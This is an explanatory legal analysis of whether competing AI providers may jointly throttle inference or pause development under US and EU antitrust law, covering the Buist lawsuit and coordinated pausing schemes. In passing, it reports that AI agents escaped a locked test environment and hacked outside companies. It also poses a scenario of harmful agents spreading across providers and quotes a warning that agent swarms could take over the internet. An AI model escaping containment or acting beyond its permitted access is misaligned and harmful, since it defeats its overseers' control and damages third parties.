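# Antitrust law and joint emergency limits on AI capacity

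## Why a joint cut in AI capacity looks like a cartel

Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, forbids rival companies from agreeing not to compete. Its main target is the cartel, a group of sellers who agree to fix a common price or to sell less so that the price rises. *Providers* are companies that sell access to AI models running on computers they own or rent. In an emergency, a provider's safest option may be to *throttle*, which means deliberately cutting how much *inference* it serves (running trained models to produce answers or actions) or how many copies of a model can run at once. If the problem can spread from one provider to another, throttling by a single company achieves little. Several providers may then want to throttle together, but such *joint throttling* is an agreement among competitors to sell less.

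In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Nicholas Felstead (2026) examined the antitrust problem for a related idea, the *coordinated pause*, in which developers agree to stop developing or releasing certain models for a time. Customers' losses are easier to see and price under throttling than under a pause, because throttling takes away service they are already using, while a pause limits future products.

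### Seventy-two hours at 60%

In a hypothetical emergency, harmful AI agents (programs that use a model to act on their own over many steps) are spreading through customer accounts at four competing providers. Nobody can yet tell the infected accounts from the healthy ones. The four providers agree to cut inference to 60% of normal for the next 72 hours, to limit the agents' computing power while engineers look for them. All the figures below are illustrative.

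Suppose the price of inference moves freely. Demand follows P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total number of units the four providers sell and P is the price at which customers will buy exactly that many. Normally each provider sells 20 units, for a total of 80, so the price is 20 and revenue is 80 × 20 = 1,600. If they all cut to 60% of that capacity, they sell 48 units, the price rises to 100 − 48 = 52, and revenue rises to 48 × 52 = 2,496. They sell 40% less, take in 56% more, and spend less on electricity. Customers who still get service pay 1,536 more (48 units at 32 extra each), and the buyers of the other 32 units go without.

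In *Antitrust Law*, notes for a course at Georgetown, Dale Collins (2026) calls this extra money a monopoly rent, the return on an artificial scarcity. A single company that owned the whole market and wanted to maximize revenue would sell 50 units, for a total of 2,500. The emergency figure happens to be almost the same, but an enforcer who looked only at price and output couldn't tell this safety measure from a cartel.

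Splitting the same arithmetic by provider shows why the agreement matters so much.

| Situation | Total output | Price | Revenue of a provider selling 12 | Revenue of a provider selling 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody throttles | 80 | 20 | none does | 400 |
| One throttles alone | 72 | 28 | 336 | 560 |
| All four throttle | 48 | 52 | 624 | none does |
| Three throttle, one breaks ranks | 56 | 44 | 528 | 880 |

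A provider that throttles alone loses money, some of it to its rivals, but when all four throttle, each of them gains. Once the others have cut, any one of them would gain even more by quietly going back to full service, so the four will want promises, monitoring and perhaps penalties for cheating. Both a serious safety agreement and a cartel need those things.

The model's obvious weakness is that providers post their prices and might well leave them unchanged for three days. Many customers also pay a fixed monthly subscription, so the harm to them is less service for the same money. On a $20 plan, a 40% cut for 3 days out of 30 costs the subscriber $20 × 3/30 × 0.4 = $0.80. Across 50 million subscribers, that comes to $40 million. A successful private plaintiff in the United States recovers three times the proven loss, which would raise the total to $120 million. A court might count differently,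 because someone who barely opened the app that week lost nearly nothing, while a business that runs its customer service on AI agents might have lost far more than the value of its subscription.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the American ban on cartels, covers every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several ..." (U.S. Code, *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*). The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that every contract restrains somebody, so a literal reading would outlaw all of private contract law. Courts therefore require a plaintiff to prove that the companies agreed and that their agreement restrains trade unreasonably.

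An agreement among competitors can be written, verbal or "inferred from conduct", according to *Price Fixing*, guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. The guidance also lists capacity among the topics that may bring scrutiny when competitors discuss them.

Independent decisions fall outside Section 1 even when they match. In the FTC's example, wheat farmers all raise their prices after a drought without talking to one another. This holds even when each firm knows how its rivals will probably react. The Supreme Court settled the point in *Theatre Enterprises*, as Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007) recounts. A plaintiff who alleges only matching behaviour won't get past the first stage of a lawsuit. In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. William Twombly* (2007), seven of the nine justices required a complaint to put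 the parallel conduct in a context that suggests an earlier agreement, according to Mondaq's *Court Rejects Traditional "No Set of Facts" Formulation of Conley v. Gibson*.

If a security agency publishes an alert about the agents at noon and each provider's engineers independently decide to throttle, there is no agreement, even if all four end up near 60%. But if the four heads of security hold a call at noon and four cuts of exactly 40% follow at one o'clock, a jury could find an agreement even though nobody on the call promised anything. The legal text *Dealing with Competitors* explains that an agreement can be inferred when companies had an opportunity to conspire and then behaved similarly at about the same time, in a way that arguably would have been unprofitable for any one of them acting alone. It lists an output cut as an example. The table would help a plaintiff show that acting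 alone was unprofitable, since the revenue of a provider that throttles alone falls from 400 to 336. A provider's best reply is that it had its own reason to cut, because the agents were damaging its customers and systems.

Public statements also carry some risk. The FTC warns about a company that announces it will raise prices if its rival does the same. "We will throttle if the others do" is a similar conditional statement, and a 2026 lawsuit, the Buist complaint, already concerns statements by AI companies about slowing down.

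### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. Under the *rule of reason*, a court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Under the *per se rule*, it condemns the agreement because of its type and hears no justification. Courts apply the per se rule to price-fixing, and normally to output limits too, because limiting output also sets the price. On the demand curve, choosing to sell 48 units is the same decision as choosing to charge 52.

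Antitrust law can apply to an agreement to limit output even if the companies aren't seeking a higher price. The FTC's guidance describes a group of oil importers who agreed to stop importing or selling lubricants in Puerto Rico to pressure the legislature into repealing an environmental fee. The agency challenged the agreement as an unlawful limit on output.

The leading case on output limits is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned college football. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) capped the number of games its member colleges could televise and punished members that sold games on their own. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that judges ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits among competitors per se, "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It declined to apply that rule to the NCAA, reasoning that sports teams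 can't sell a contest without first agreeing on rules, so some restraints are "essential if the product is to be available at all".

The NCAA lost anyway. Its plan had raised prices and reduced output, so it bore a "heavy burden" of showing a competitive justification, and it had none. The Court also rejected two arguments that a provider's lawyers might make. Good motives don't save an otherwise anticompetitive practice. And a plaintiff doesn't have to prove market power, meaning the ability to raise prices above the competitive level, when the defendants have agreed on a naked limit on price or output, one that serves no larger joint project. So defendants who win the argument over which rule applies get a chance to justify their agreement, but little else.

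The four providers would struggle even to get that far. Each already sells inference without needing a rival's consent, so the football exception doesn't fit. Their best argument is probably that the agreement increased output. A 40% cut for three days removes the equivalent of 1.2 days of service. If the agents would otherwise have forced every provider offline for two full days, customers got more inference over the week under the agreement. The Court in the NCAA case treated higher output as the sign of a real efficiency, so this is at least the right type of argument. But the providers would have to prove that the two-day outage was coming, and in the first hour of an emergency they may have little more than a well-founded fear of one.

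### Safety as a defence

The providers would most want to argue that people were in danger. The Supreme Court rejected a version of this argument in *Professional Engineers*.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members and a code of ethics that forbade them to submit competitive bids. Clients had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the Society argued that price competition would push engineers into careless work to cut prices, making bridges and buildings dangerous. The trial court made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't need to. Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and a defence that competition is itself dangerous amounts to "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court added that exceptions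 for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people.

A three-day emergency measure differs from the engineers' ban, which was permanent and covered every project, simple or complicated. As the Court pointed out, the ban could protect the public only by keeping fees up. Throttling works by leaving harmful agents with less computing power, and any rise in price is a side effect. The Court also relied on the idea that buyers who can choose among offers will consider safety as well as price, which holds less well when the victims are not the buyers. Felstead argues that AI risks in general are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction, so a court might look more favorably on an agreement to contain them. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer,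 and that risk did not persuade the Court to allow the ban.

Keeping a joint cut short may do little to protect it under antitrust law. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About 100 lawyers in Washington made their living defending poor people, for which the city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. On 6 September 1983, about 90% of them stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. Within ten days, the officials who ran the criminal courts thought the system was near collapse. The city gave in, and the lawyers were back at work about two weeks after they had stopped. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low and that the new ones had bought better representation for the accused. It still held that the boycott was a naked restraint on price and output,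 and so a plain violation of antitrust law, because it was "not our task to pass upon the social utility or political wisdom" of such agreements.

The providers could answer that, unlike the lawyers, they are not seeking more money. This is their strongest distinction, and freezing prices and crediting customers for the lost service would strengthen it. But good motives count for little in these cases, so the providers would be asking a court to extend the law in their favour. A cautious lawyer would assume that *Professional Engineers* covers the 72-hour cut.

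Two less prominent passages in that case leave a little room for joint safety measures. In a footnote, the Court noted that judges had upheld safety-related limits on how a product is marketed, so long as these did no harm to competition and merely supported a seller's genuine effort to keep the public safe or to avoid liability for its product. The footnote doesn't cover a 40% cut across four rivals, because it concerns one seller and its own product, and such a cut plainly affects competition. An agreement to share the technical fingerprints of the harmful agents, with each provider then blocking whatever it finds, would come much closer. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, wrote separately that the Court didn't need to decide whether, for the professions, the rule of reason could ever count benefits other than competition. For Blackmun, the engineers' rule failed because it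 was "grossly overbroad": it stopped clients from comparing prices even when every engineer had full information about the job. An across-the-board throttle is open to the same objection, because it restricts healthy accounts as much as infected ones. The providers would need to show that they couldn't have targeted it better in the time they had.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Nobody is likely to get a ruling inside 72 hours. The lawsuits would come afterwards, from several directions at once.

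The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases. A corporation faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million and ten years in prison. According to the FTC's overview of the antitrust laws, the maximum fine can rise to twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss if either amount is over $100 million. The loss in the subscription example is $40 million, so the $100 million maximum would still apply. Every Sherman Act violation is technically a felony, but the Justice Department's *Antitrust Statutes*, from an archived manual for its prosecutors, reserves criminal charges for naked or per se unlawful restraints among competitors. How the cut is classified therefore largely decides whether the providers' executives risk prison, as well as whether the providers may defend themselves in a civil case. An openly announced cut in response to a visible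 emergency would be an unattractive case to prosecute, but the executives would be relying on the prosecutors' judgement.

The FTC doesn't enforce the Sherman Act directly, but it can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general can also sue, either under federal law on behalf of their residents or under their own states' antitrust laws. Felstead points out that federal enforcement discretion doesn't bind them, so they can sue even if the Justice Department chooses not to.

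Customers can also sue for damages or an injunction. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation can recover three times the damage, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. In the example, the trebled subscription claims come to $120 million. The companies could pay that, since together they bill those subscribers $1 billion a month. Claims from business customers would be harder to predict and could be much larger. Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation is enough by itself to deter a company's general counsel.

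One provider could have to pay the whole judgment. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a buyer of concrete in New Orleans sued one seller for conspiring to raise prices, and that seller tried to make the other alleged conspirators pay their share. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that federal law gives an antitrust defendant no right to such a contribution. The smallest of the four providers, which perhaps joined only because the other three asked, could therefore owe the full $120 million, even though its rivals' subscribers suffered most of the losses. The Court acknowledged the concern that such severe penalties might deter companies from legitimate agreements, but left the matter to Congress.

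### The European rule

The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their trade associations and looser "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. It lists agreements that "limit or control production" as an example. Lawyers call an agreement a *restriction by object* when it is so harmful by nature that no one has to prove its effects, a category roughly similar to the American per se rule. The second paragraph makes prohibited agreements void. The third, which has no American equivalent, exempts an agreement that improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and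 substantial competition remains. Even a restriction by object can in principle qualify, so the four providers could make an argument in Europe that the per se rule rules out in the United States. The European courts' treatment of a plan to cut beef-processing capacity in Ireland suggests that this argument would be hard to win.

### Four possible routes

A provider could cut capacity alone, since Section 1 covers only agreements. *Professional Engineers* confirms that antitrust law doesn't bar an individual seller from holding back for safety. But as the table shows, that provider would lose revenue while its rivals gained, and the agents could move to whichever provider was still running at full capacity.

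The four could **get clearance** before they act. The usual way is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the department could encourage AI companies to ask for one. State attorneys general and customers could still sue, because the letter would settle only the department's intentions. Getting a letter also takes time, and in an emergency of this kind the providers might have only an afternoon.

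They could **get an exemption**, a statute or order that puts the conduct outside antitrust law or gives them a defence. In *Professional Engineers*, the Court said that anyone who thinks competition works badly in a particular industry should take the argument to Congress, which has already made exceptions for farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers, among others. No existing exception obviously fits throttling. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which softens antitrust law for joint research, expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead notes.

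The government could also order the cut. Felstead regards a binding legal duty as the cleanest answer, because companies that obey one are not conspiring with each other. A separate doctrine, state-action immunity, can protect restraints that an American state itself imposes and supervises. The providers may ask the government together for the order, since the Sherman Act doesn't cover mere attempts to influence the making or enforcement of laws. That protection doesn't extend to a joint cut they start while waiting for an answer. The Washington lawyers were also seeking government action, and the Court held them liable for what they did in the meantime.

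## The 2026 lawsuit over the AI slowdown statements

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They accused the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* concerns the pace of development rather than throttling, but it raises the question in an American court of whether competing AI companies may hold back together for safety.

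### From the staff petition to the talks between labs

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. More than 1,200 people signed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the petition's wording. That same month, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

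Anthropic's chief executive took up the petition's theme on 12 September. Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
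2. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He said the government wouldn't have to take part in the labs' discussions, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Kaitlyn Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026).

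The other three companies' leaders replied the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

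Altman then wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements, but "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. This statement has become central to the lawsuit. Huamani presents it as a response to the essay but gives no date, so a reader could take it for one of the replies of 12 September. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, dates it to 14 September, two days after the essay. The later date is more likely, because Berkowitz's account of the 12th quotes only Altman's agreement with Amodei, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported separately on 15 September that OpenAI wouldn't wait for Congress.

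According to Stan's chronology, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If so, the three labs were talking before Amodei publicly asked for a waiver.

### What the subscribers allege

The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they live in Florida and California and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They claim that the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, and that this makes a paid subscription less valuable. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

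According to Stan, the plaintiffs rely on press reports and named executives' public statements, and describe a deal that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay is the offer and the replies are the acceptance. The complaint contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

The plaintiffs object to companies replacing their individual accountability with collective restraint, which the plaintiffs call an illegal "shortcut." They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern its safety. They also don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their argument is close to the Supreme Court's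 reasoning in *Professional Engineers*, which assumed that competition generally serves safety too.

As of early December 2026, the case was less than three months old. The companies' first real chance to end it is a motion to dismiss. In ruling on that motion, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they could amount to a violation.

### Agreeing with an essay

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* sets the standard for that motion. Telephone and internet subscribers accused the regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They cited the companies' matching behaviour and a newspaper interview in which the head of one company, Qwest, suggested that moving into a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to make an agreement plausible, because the behaviour fitted independent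 self-interest equally well. The Court also let judges read the whole article when a complaint quotes part of it. In the full interview, the Qwest executive had given a business reason for staying out.

The phone companies had plainly behaved alike, but almost nothing showed that they had agreed to do so. In *Buist*, the AI executives used the word "agree" in public, but the complaint offers much less evidence that anyone has slowed down as a result.

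It's also hard to say what the executives agreed to do. "Dario is right" endorses an opinion. Amodei's second step doesn't specify a rate of progress, a start date or a type of model, and Hassabis said the details were open. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear whether the companies would agree on what "slow" means. The essay also made the legally difficult coordination depend on government support, so a company that accepted the proposal as written would have accepted a plan to coordinate after the government allowed it.

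The most definite promise was about the evaluators, but it helps the plaintiffs least. Anthropic committed unconditionally, and OpenAI then chose to do the same. Copying a rival's public decision is lawful, and giving evaluators an office and a laptop doesn't by itself limit a company's output.

The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. It asked them to require other cinemas to charge at least 25 cents for certain evening films and to stop showing those films in double features. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had spoken to one another, but the Supreme Court held that such proof wasn't necessary because each distributor knew that the plan called for joint action and took part. Amodei's essay was likewise an open invitation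 to a small group of rivals who could see one another's answers. But the cinema chain's letter had exact terms, and the distributors changed their contracts to follow them.

In more recent litigation, public statements have at least helped a case get past its first stage. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington refused to dismiss a suit by passengers who accused American, Delta, Southwest and United of jointly limiting the number of seats they flew. The passengers relied partly on airline executives' public praise for "capacity discipline". American and Southwest later settled for a combined $60 million. Unlike the AI subscribers, the passengers could also cite years of seat figures.

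Two other facts help the plaintiffs. First, the July petition suggests that slowing down alone would be against a lab's commercial interest, and courts treat conduct against a company's own interest as one sign of an agreement. Amodei's essay supports the same inference by recommending coordinated pacing as a way for developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Second, Lehane confirmed that three of the four defendants had been in private contact. Working together for several weeks isn't an agreement to slow down, and the work may have been entirely about testing or security. If they also discussed the pace of development, they could have agreed on the terms that are missing from the public statements. The plaintiffs can demand records of the talks only if the case survives a motion to dismiss.

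The evidence is thinnest against SpaceXAI. Lehane didn't name the company, and Berkowitz notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. The case against it seems to rest mainly on a three-word post. The claim of an agreement is arguable against the other three companies, but weak unless more emerges about the talks.

### The waiver request as evidence

The rule that rivals may lobby the government together comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't cover joint attempts to persuade lawmakers or the executive, whatever the motive. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to large coal companies and a union that had lobbied federal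 officials in order to drive out small mines. This protection, called *Noerr-Pennington immunity*, doesn't cover shams, such as groundless proceedings that a company brings only to burden a rival with the process.

The July petition was addressed to the government, so the doctrine should protect it. It should also protect Amodei's request for a waiver and any joint lobbying for a law that would slow every developer. It wouldn't protect a joint slowdown that the companies began in the meantime, just as it didn't protect the Washington lawyers' boycott. The Supreme Court had also denied immunity in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), in which steel conduit makers packed a private association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Many state and local governments routinely adopted that code as law, but the association was still a private body.

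The *Buist* plaintiffs accept most of this, since they say they do not object to lobbying. They instead use the waiver request as evidence of what the companies knew. As Stan describes the argument, Amodei's request shows that the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and going ahead without a waiver shows intent. A footnote in *Pennington* gives the plaintiffs some support, because it allows a judge to admit protected lobbying as evidence if it helps show the purpose and character of other conduct that is open to challenge.

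Amodei's request for a waiver is weak evidence that the companies were already coordinating. The essay described the coordination as still to come, so the request fits a company that was holding off at least as well as one that had already started. It may also show only caution. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are more suspicious and call the request for an exemption a ruse, but even a ruse would not prove that the companies had already agreed to anything.

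Altman's remark also reads differently in full. He said OpenAI wouldn't wait to begin "the work of providing this confidence", meaning confidence that its AI is safe. A company can do this work alone. Under *Twombly*, a judge can read the whole post and decide whether it was about coordination.

Knowledge of the legal risk, which the plaintiffs emphasize, matters less in a civil case than in a criminal one. A company can be liable in a civil case for an unreasonable agreement without knowing that it was illegal, and worrying about antitrust law does not make a company liable if there was no agreement. In a criminal case, prosecutors generally have to prove intent, so a record of doubts about legality would be more dangerous.

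This part of the suit is a problem for providers in an emergency. Suppose four of them ask the Justice Department at noon whether they may jointly limit AI capacity, get no answer, and start at one o'clock because the harmful agents are still spreading. A plaintiff would say, as the *Buist* plaintiffs say about September, that the companies knew they needed permission and went ahead without it. Not asking would leave less evidence against them, so providers would have a reason to stay silent when the government needs to know what is going on.

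In September, the second step of Amodei's plan was for companies to coordinate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, it is for "democratic governments and industry" to work together, and Amodei calls Anthropic's own measures "voluntary and unilateral". The new essay also proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Whether or not the lawsuit prompted the change, the November version is much safer under antitrust law because it involves a company acting alone and asking for a binding law.

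### Putting a price on slower progress

To recover damages, a private plaintiff must already have lost something. American law counts a consumer's money as property, so a subscriber who overpaid because of an illegal agreement can sue. The *Buist* plaintiffs, however, filed six days after Amodei's essay. They were presumably paying the same price for the same service as the week before, and they say they lost some of the improvement they would otherwise have received.

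Suppose a better model would have arrived on 1 December but the alleged agreement delays it until 1 January. If the improvement is worth $2 a month to someone on a $20 plan, the delay costs that subscriber $2. For 50 million subscribers the loss would be $100 million, or $300 million after trebling. The plaintiffs would have to prove each of these numbers. They would also have to prove that the model could have been ready in December, that the agreement caused the delay, and that the company wouldn't have raised its price or kept the model for a more expensive plan.

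Causation would be particularly hard to prove. Axios reports that OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach, well before the September statements. A lab whose agents have just broken into another company has its own good reasons to slow down. Courts accept fairly rough estimates of how much a plaintiff lost, since the wrongdoer caused the uncertainty, but the plaintiff first has to prove that there was a loss.

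The request for an injunction avoids part of this difficulty because the Clayton Act, which governs private antitrust suits, allows an injunction against a loss that is only threatened. The request still requires a plausible agreement, however. An injunction could stop the companies from coordinating their pace, but it would probably not force any of them to train models faster.

### Carmakers who held back technology

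Governments have previously accused rivals of jointly slowing a technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce pollution from cars. According to the government, they agreed to install new devices only on a common schedule. They allegedly told California that exhaust controls couldn't be ready before the 1967 models, then fitted them to the 1966 models after independent firms won approval for their own devices.

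The carmakers settled that October without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license certain patents without royalties. It shows that the Justice Department regarded a joint delay in technology as a Section 1 violation, even without an agreement on car prices. But because the case settled, no court decided whether the per se rule applied to such a delay.

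Private suits followed, including one by farmers who sought damages because smog had harmed their crops. In 1973 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the court hearing *Buist*, held that the farmers couldn't recover because their losses were too remote from the market in which the carmakers had allegedly stopped competing. AI subscribers are better placed to sue, since they buy the products that the companies allegedly agreed to improve more slowly.

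The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, decided a similar case in July 2021. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. A car with a bigger AdBlue tank can clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The companies reached an understanding on tank sizes and refill ranges, which removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object and fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. All three companies admitted their part, but Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

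That was the Commission's first cartel decision based purely on limits to technical development, and the Commission reduced the fines because the theory was new. It also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank and shared software for dosing the liquid. AI labs could probably share test methods in Europe with little risk, but an agreement not to train beyond a certain level would look more like the carmakers' agreement on tank sizes.

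Both groups of carmakers were accused of holding back equipment that protected the public, whereas the AI companies would say they want to slow a technology that endangers the public. The moral difference is large but may count for less in law. *Professional Engineers* gives American courts little room to consider it, and Article 101 lists limits on "technical development" beside limits on production. The companies have a better argument on the facts, because nothing in the September statements is nearly as specific as the schedules and tank sizes that the carmakers' engineers settled on over years of meetings.

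### When the service is already sold

ChatGPT subscribers had already brought an antitrust claim over restricted computing power. In a suit filed in October 2025, they alleged that Microsoft had used its exclusive contract to supply OpenAI with computing power to keep that power scarce, making ChatGPT more expensive and worse. The court dismissed the antitrust claim in September 2026. A suit over joint throttling would have a simpler theory, because direct competitors would have agreed to cut output. The Microsoft contract was mainly a deal between a supplier and its customer, and courts judge most such deals under the rule of reason. Each subscriber in a joint throttling suit would also have bought from one of the companies that made the cut. In the Microsoft case, the subscribers had bought from OpenAI, and federal law generally denies damages to buyers who bear an overcharge only through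 a middleman.

The main weaknesses of *Buist* would also disappear if four providers cut inference to 60% for 72 hours. A plaintiff wouldn't have to estimate how good a model might have been by December, because the providers' own records would show how much they served before and during the cut. The agreement would specify a percentage and a number of hours, and a simultaneous 40% drop at four companies would be strong evidence that they had acted on it. Subscribers could show that they received less service than they paid for, and the $0.80 that each lost in the earlier example follows from the price of the plan and the size of the cut.

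The same directness would let providers point to a specific threat and show how the cut was linked to the harm it was meant to stop, which the *Buist* defendants cannot do. That would help providers with a jury and perhaps with prosecutors, though the safety defence remains weak under Section 1.

A company that reduces a service it has already sold risks claims of misleading advertising as well as antitrust claims. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California narrowed a proposed class action against Anthropic but let it continue. The subscribers say that Anthropic misled them about how much usage the most expensive versions of Claude include, and the judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading". The subscribers don't need to prove an agreement between rivals, so a provider that throttled alone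 could face a similar claim if it had promised customers a set amount of use without reserving the right to cut it in an emergency. An antitrust exemption would not protect it from that claim.

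## Coordinated pausing schemes and how their design changes the legal risk

The September statements at issue in *Buist* did not specify what would trigger a slowdown, who would check it or when it would end. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had answered these questions for a coordinated pause three years earlier, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). The antitrust risk varies across the four versions of their scheme, which differ mainly in how firmly the developers bind themselves.

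### One scheme in four versions

The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their own similar models and research.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
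5. Developers resume only when they reach set safety thresholds.

Most of the antitrust problem comes from the third step, in which a developer stops work because a rival's model failed a test.

In what Alaga and Schuett call voluntary pausing, developers face public pressure to pause, but they haven't promised to and no law requires it. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) sees little antitrust risk here because there is no agreement.

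Under a pausing agreement, developers contract with one another to hire a third party to run the tests, to tell the others when a model fails, and to pause until it is safe to resume. Felstead sees considerable antitrust risk because a court could treat the contract as a plain limit on output and hold it illegal per se.

In the shared-auditor version, separate contracts with the same auditor replace that contract. Each developer agrees to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Felstead thinks this may still work like a joint output limit, because one company's failed test suppresses another's output. But if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests, with no discretion over the result, the developers might have an argument for the rule of reason. Felstead later called this version "more defensible" than a direct agreement.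 The argument draws on the college football case, in which the product could not exist without some cooperation, whereas AI companies plainly can sell models without a shared auditor.

In the last version, a law requires the tests and the pauses. Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

A promise can also move from one category to another as a company carries it out. Felstead's example is OpenAI's charter, in which the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's agreement, but the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Throttling could raise the same problem. A provider that cuts its service alone is safe under Section 1, but if it first arranges for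 a rival to take over its hospital customers, the two companies have made an agreement that could be challenged.

### Can a pause work without proving an agreement?

Felstead's most worrying claim is that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notice, verification and penalties for defectors) also prove an agreement and its terms. If that is right, developers cannot have a pause that both works and is clearly lawful. The claim holds better for some of these features than for others.

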